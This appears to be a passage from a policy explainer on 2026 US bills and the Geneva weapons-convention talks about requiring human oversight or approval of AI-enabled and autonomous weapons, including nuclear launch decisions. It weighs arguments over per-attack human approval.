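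The human safeguards in the Coons-Reed bill are less permanent. The long title of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) puts a policy of "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems" before the review requirements. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The secretary could also exempt a weapon from some legal and review requirements after finding it "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. Just Security reports that such a weapon would still need continuous human supervision, and that Congress could object.

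Neither bill requires a person to approve each attack, so a loitering munition that passed its tests could still choose which launcher to strike. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would block the elimination of human involvement in the kill chain, but this is true only in a loose sense. Kelly voted against the whole defence bill in committee because he objected to its cost and to the president's conduct of the war with Iran.

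### Bills with stricter tests

Some other proposals come closer to requiring approval. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced on July 17. The bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone could be enough, so a person watching a weapon that fires by itself might qualify.

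The same bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. This requirement is the most direct attempt to deal with decision-support tools, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. The targeting database that reportedly mislabelled the school dates from the 1980s, so it is a non-AI source. A commander could have checked Maven's recommendation against it and found a match. A better rule would require recent, independent evidence.

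Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgment, but would let the secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than a trained human operator. This test has the advantage of comparing the weapon with real people, but testers would still have to decide which errors to count, because errors such as missing a tank and hitting a bus differ in seriousness.

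### The House version and the final bill

Section 1524 of the House defence bill would give the department a year from enactment to update the directive. The new policy would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. That wording covers Maven's target rankings, so the House bill would end the exclusion of decision-support tools more explicitly than the Senate committee's proposal would.

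The House leaves most of the policy's content to the department. The updated policy would have to cover testing, traceability and human intervention, and include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. In the passage that Basumallik and colleagues quote, the aim is to "preserve existing human command responsibility", which the department could argue it already does. The strongest compromise would combine the House's coverage of tools with the Senate's more detailed duties.

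The bill had no final text by mid-November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. In the Senate, a July 14 vote to begin considering the committee's version failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. The Senate had not taken up the bill again by November 17, but staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise that Congress could pass before the session ended.

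Unless enacted, both bills expire on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress convenes. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and Reed, who helped write the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate committee and would then control the next draft. Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. As of November 12, Democrats and their allies had won at least 55 Senate seats, and Democrats had won at least 255 House seats. None of these provisions binds a commander until the president signs a bill or Congress overrides his veto.

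### A stricter rule for nuclear weapons

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. This commitment is policy, which a later administration can replace. The Senate committee's text would ban by law the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023.

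The proposed ban would be harder to undo than the existing policy, but narrower. Suppose software wrongly reports that enemy missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, which arguably satisfies the ban. The existing policy also requires a person to be involved in steps critical to the president's decision, which surely include confirming the warning.

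Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), introduced on June 2, would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's text has no such ban. It would allow software to rank forty missile silos and recommend which to hit first, provided a human ordered the launch. Gillibrand's bill would also bar AI from ranking the targets. The bill would need to define AI carefully, since planners presumably use ordinary computer programs to match warheads with targets.

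A strict rule is easier to accept for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, while a conventional campaign like the one in Iran involves hundreds of strikes a day and many people with authority to order them.

### What countries agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus and hold a review conference every five years. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a digest of reports by Reuters, the Guardian and other news organizations, describes the latest conference, which ended on November 21, 2026.

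The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. In a November 4 working paper, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Russia and Israel also opposed the push for binding rules. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately delaying the talks but told the Guardian that the US delegates had tried to reach consensus.

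The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with 2028 as the target. Thoeni explained that some of them had rejected the word "negotiate". The instrument may not be legally binding. The United States got a shorter timetable than it wanted but kept the option of a voluntary text. Because any member can block consensus, the United States can also refuse a binding text in 2028.

The Guardian listed two US allies, France and Germany, among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both reports could be accurate, since a country could hold these positions at different stages of a negotiation.

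In its working paper, the United States argued that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that countries can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create one set of rules for countries that ratify it and another for those that do not. Most arms treaties create this split, but a treaty can still work despite it. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but NPR reports that over time it stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile. Other pressures may have contributed, so this one case cannot show that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same effect.

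### Whether the law should require a person to approve each attack

A requirement that a person approve every target would go beyond the directive, the Senate committee's text and anything the countries in Geneva agreed. Its supporters argue first that naming an approver for each attack would improve accountability, because investigators would know whose decision to examine. They add that no later secretary could quietly drop the practice. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, also objects in principle to life-and-death decisions "determined by an algorithm". The Red Cross worries that a weapon may not recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, whom the law protects.

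The United States countered in its working paper by repeating its 2018 argument that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. *Banner and Backbone* found no testing data to support this claim in its review of coverage of the talks. Slotkin's waiver offers one way to settle the question, because the department would have to show the error rates before removing the person from the decision.

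The strongest practical objection is that human approval may be too slow for air defence. Suppose sixty drones approach a base at 180 kilometres an hour and appear on its sensors five kilometres away. They will arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can deal with twenty of them, and the other forty get through.

Most advocates of a strict rule accept an exception for defending a base against incoming attack. The Beyer bill exempts missile defence, and Kelly's bill protects weapons that intercept "incoming threats" under human supervision. Kelly's wording covers a base's defences more clearly, because a gun that shoots down small drones is not obviously a missile-defence system.

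The objection that human approval takes too long is weaker for attacks on ground targets. In the hypothetical strike on a missile launcher, approval took only about two of the seventeen minutes between detection and the order.

The objection about jamming is harder to answer. If a drone may attack only after an operator approves, an enemy can prevent the attack by cutting the radio link. One reply is that the law could accept approval before launch. An operator who selected nine tanks parked by a bridge could let the drones finish the attack after losing contact, as the directive already permits for semi-autonomous weapons. But if the tanks moved out of sight during the flight, the drones would have to abandon the attack. Supporters should acknowledge that, against an enemy with good jammers and mobile forces, the rule would keep the military from hitting some targets it could otherwise lawfully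 attack.

Another concern is what other countries will do. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, warns that failing to match Chinese and Russian investment in military AI "risks ceding decisive military advantage". A treaty would not fully remove that concern, because inspectors often cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it needs an operator's consent. A country could sign the treaty, demonstrate its drones with the approval setting on, and turn the setting off in a war.

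An adversary's use of autonomous weapons supports having US defences that can respond without waiting for human approval, and perhaps autonomous weapons for fighting ships and aircraft far from civilians. It is a much weaker argument for a munition that hunts for individual men in a town, because the enemy's use of autonomy does not improve the munition's judgment. Congress could require human approval for attacks on people and leave more latitude for attacks on objects, a distinction the directive already uses in its exemptions.

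Even a strict approval rule could become a formality. Just Security points out that none of the Senate proposals specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. Congress could require the department to cap how many approvals each officer can give per hour, though commanders would object that the right cap depends on the targets.

New technology may also make any law Congress writes outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive law expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to revisit it. That would let them correct a bad rule quickly, but the requirement for a human decision would lapse whenever Congress failed to act in time.
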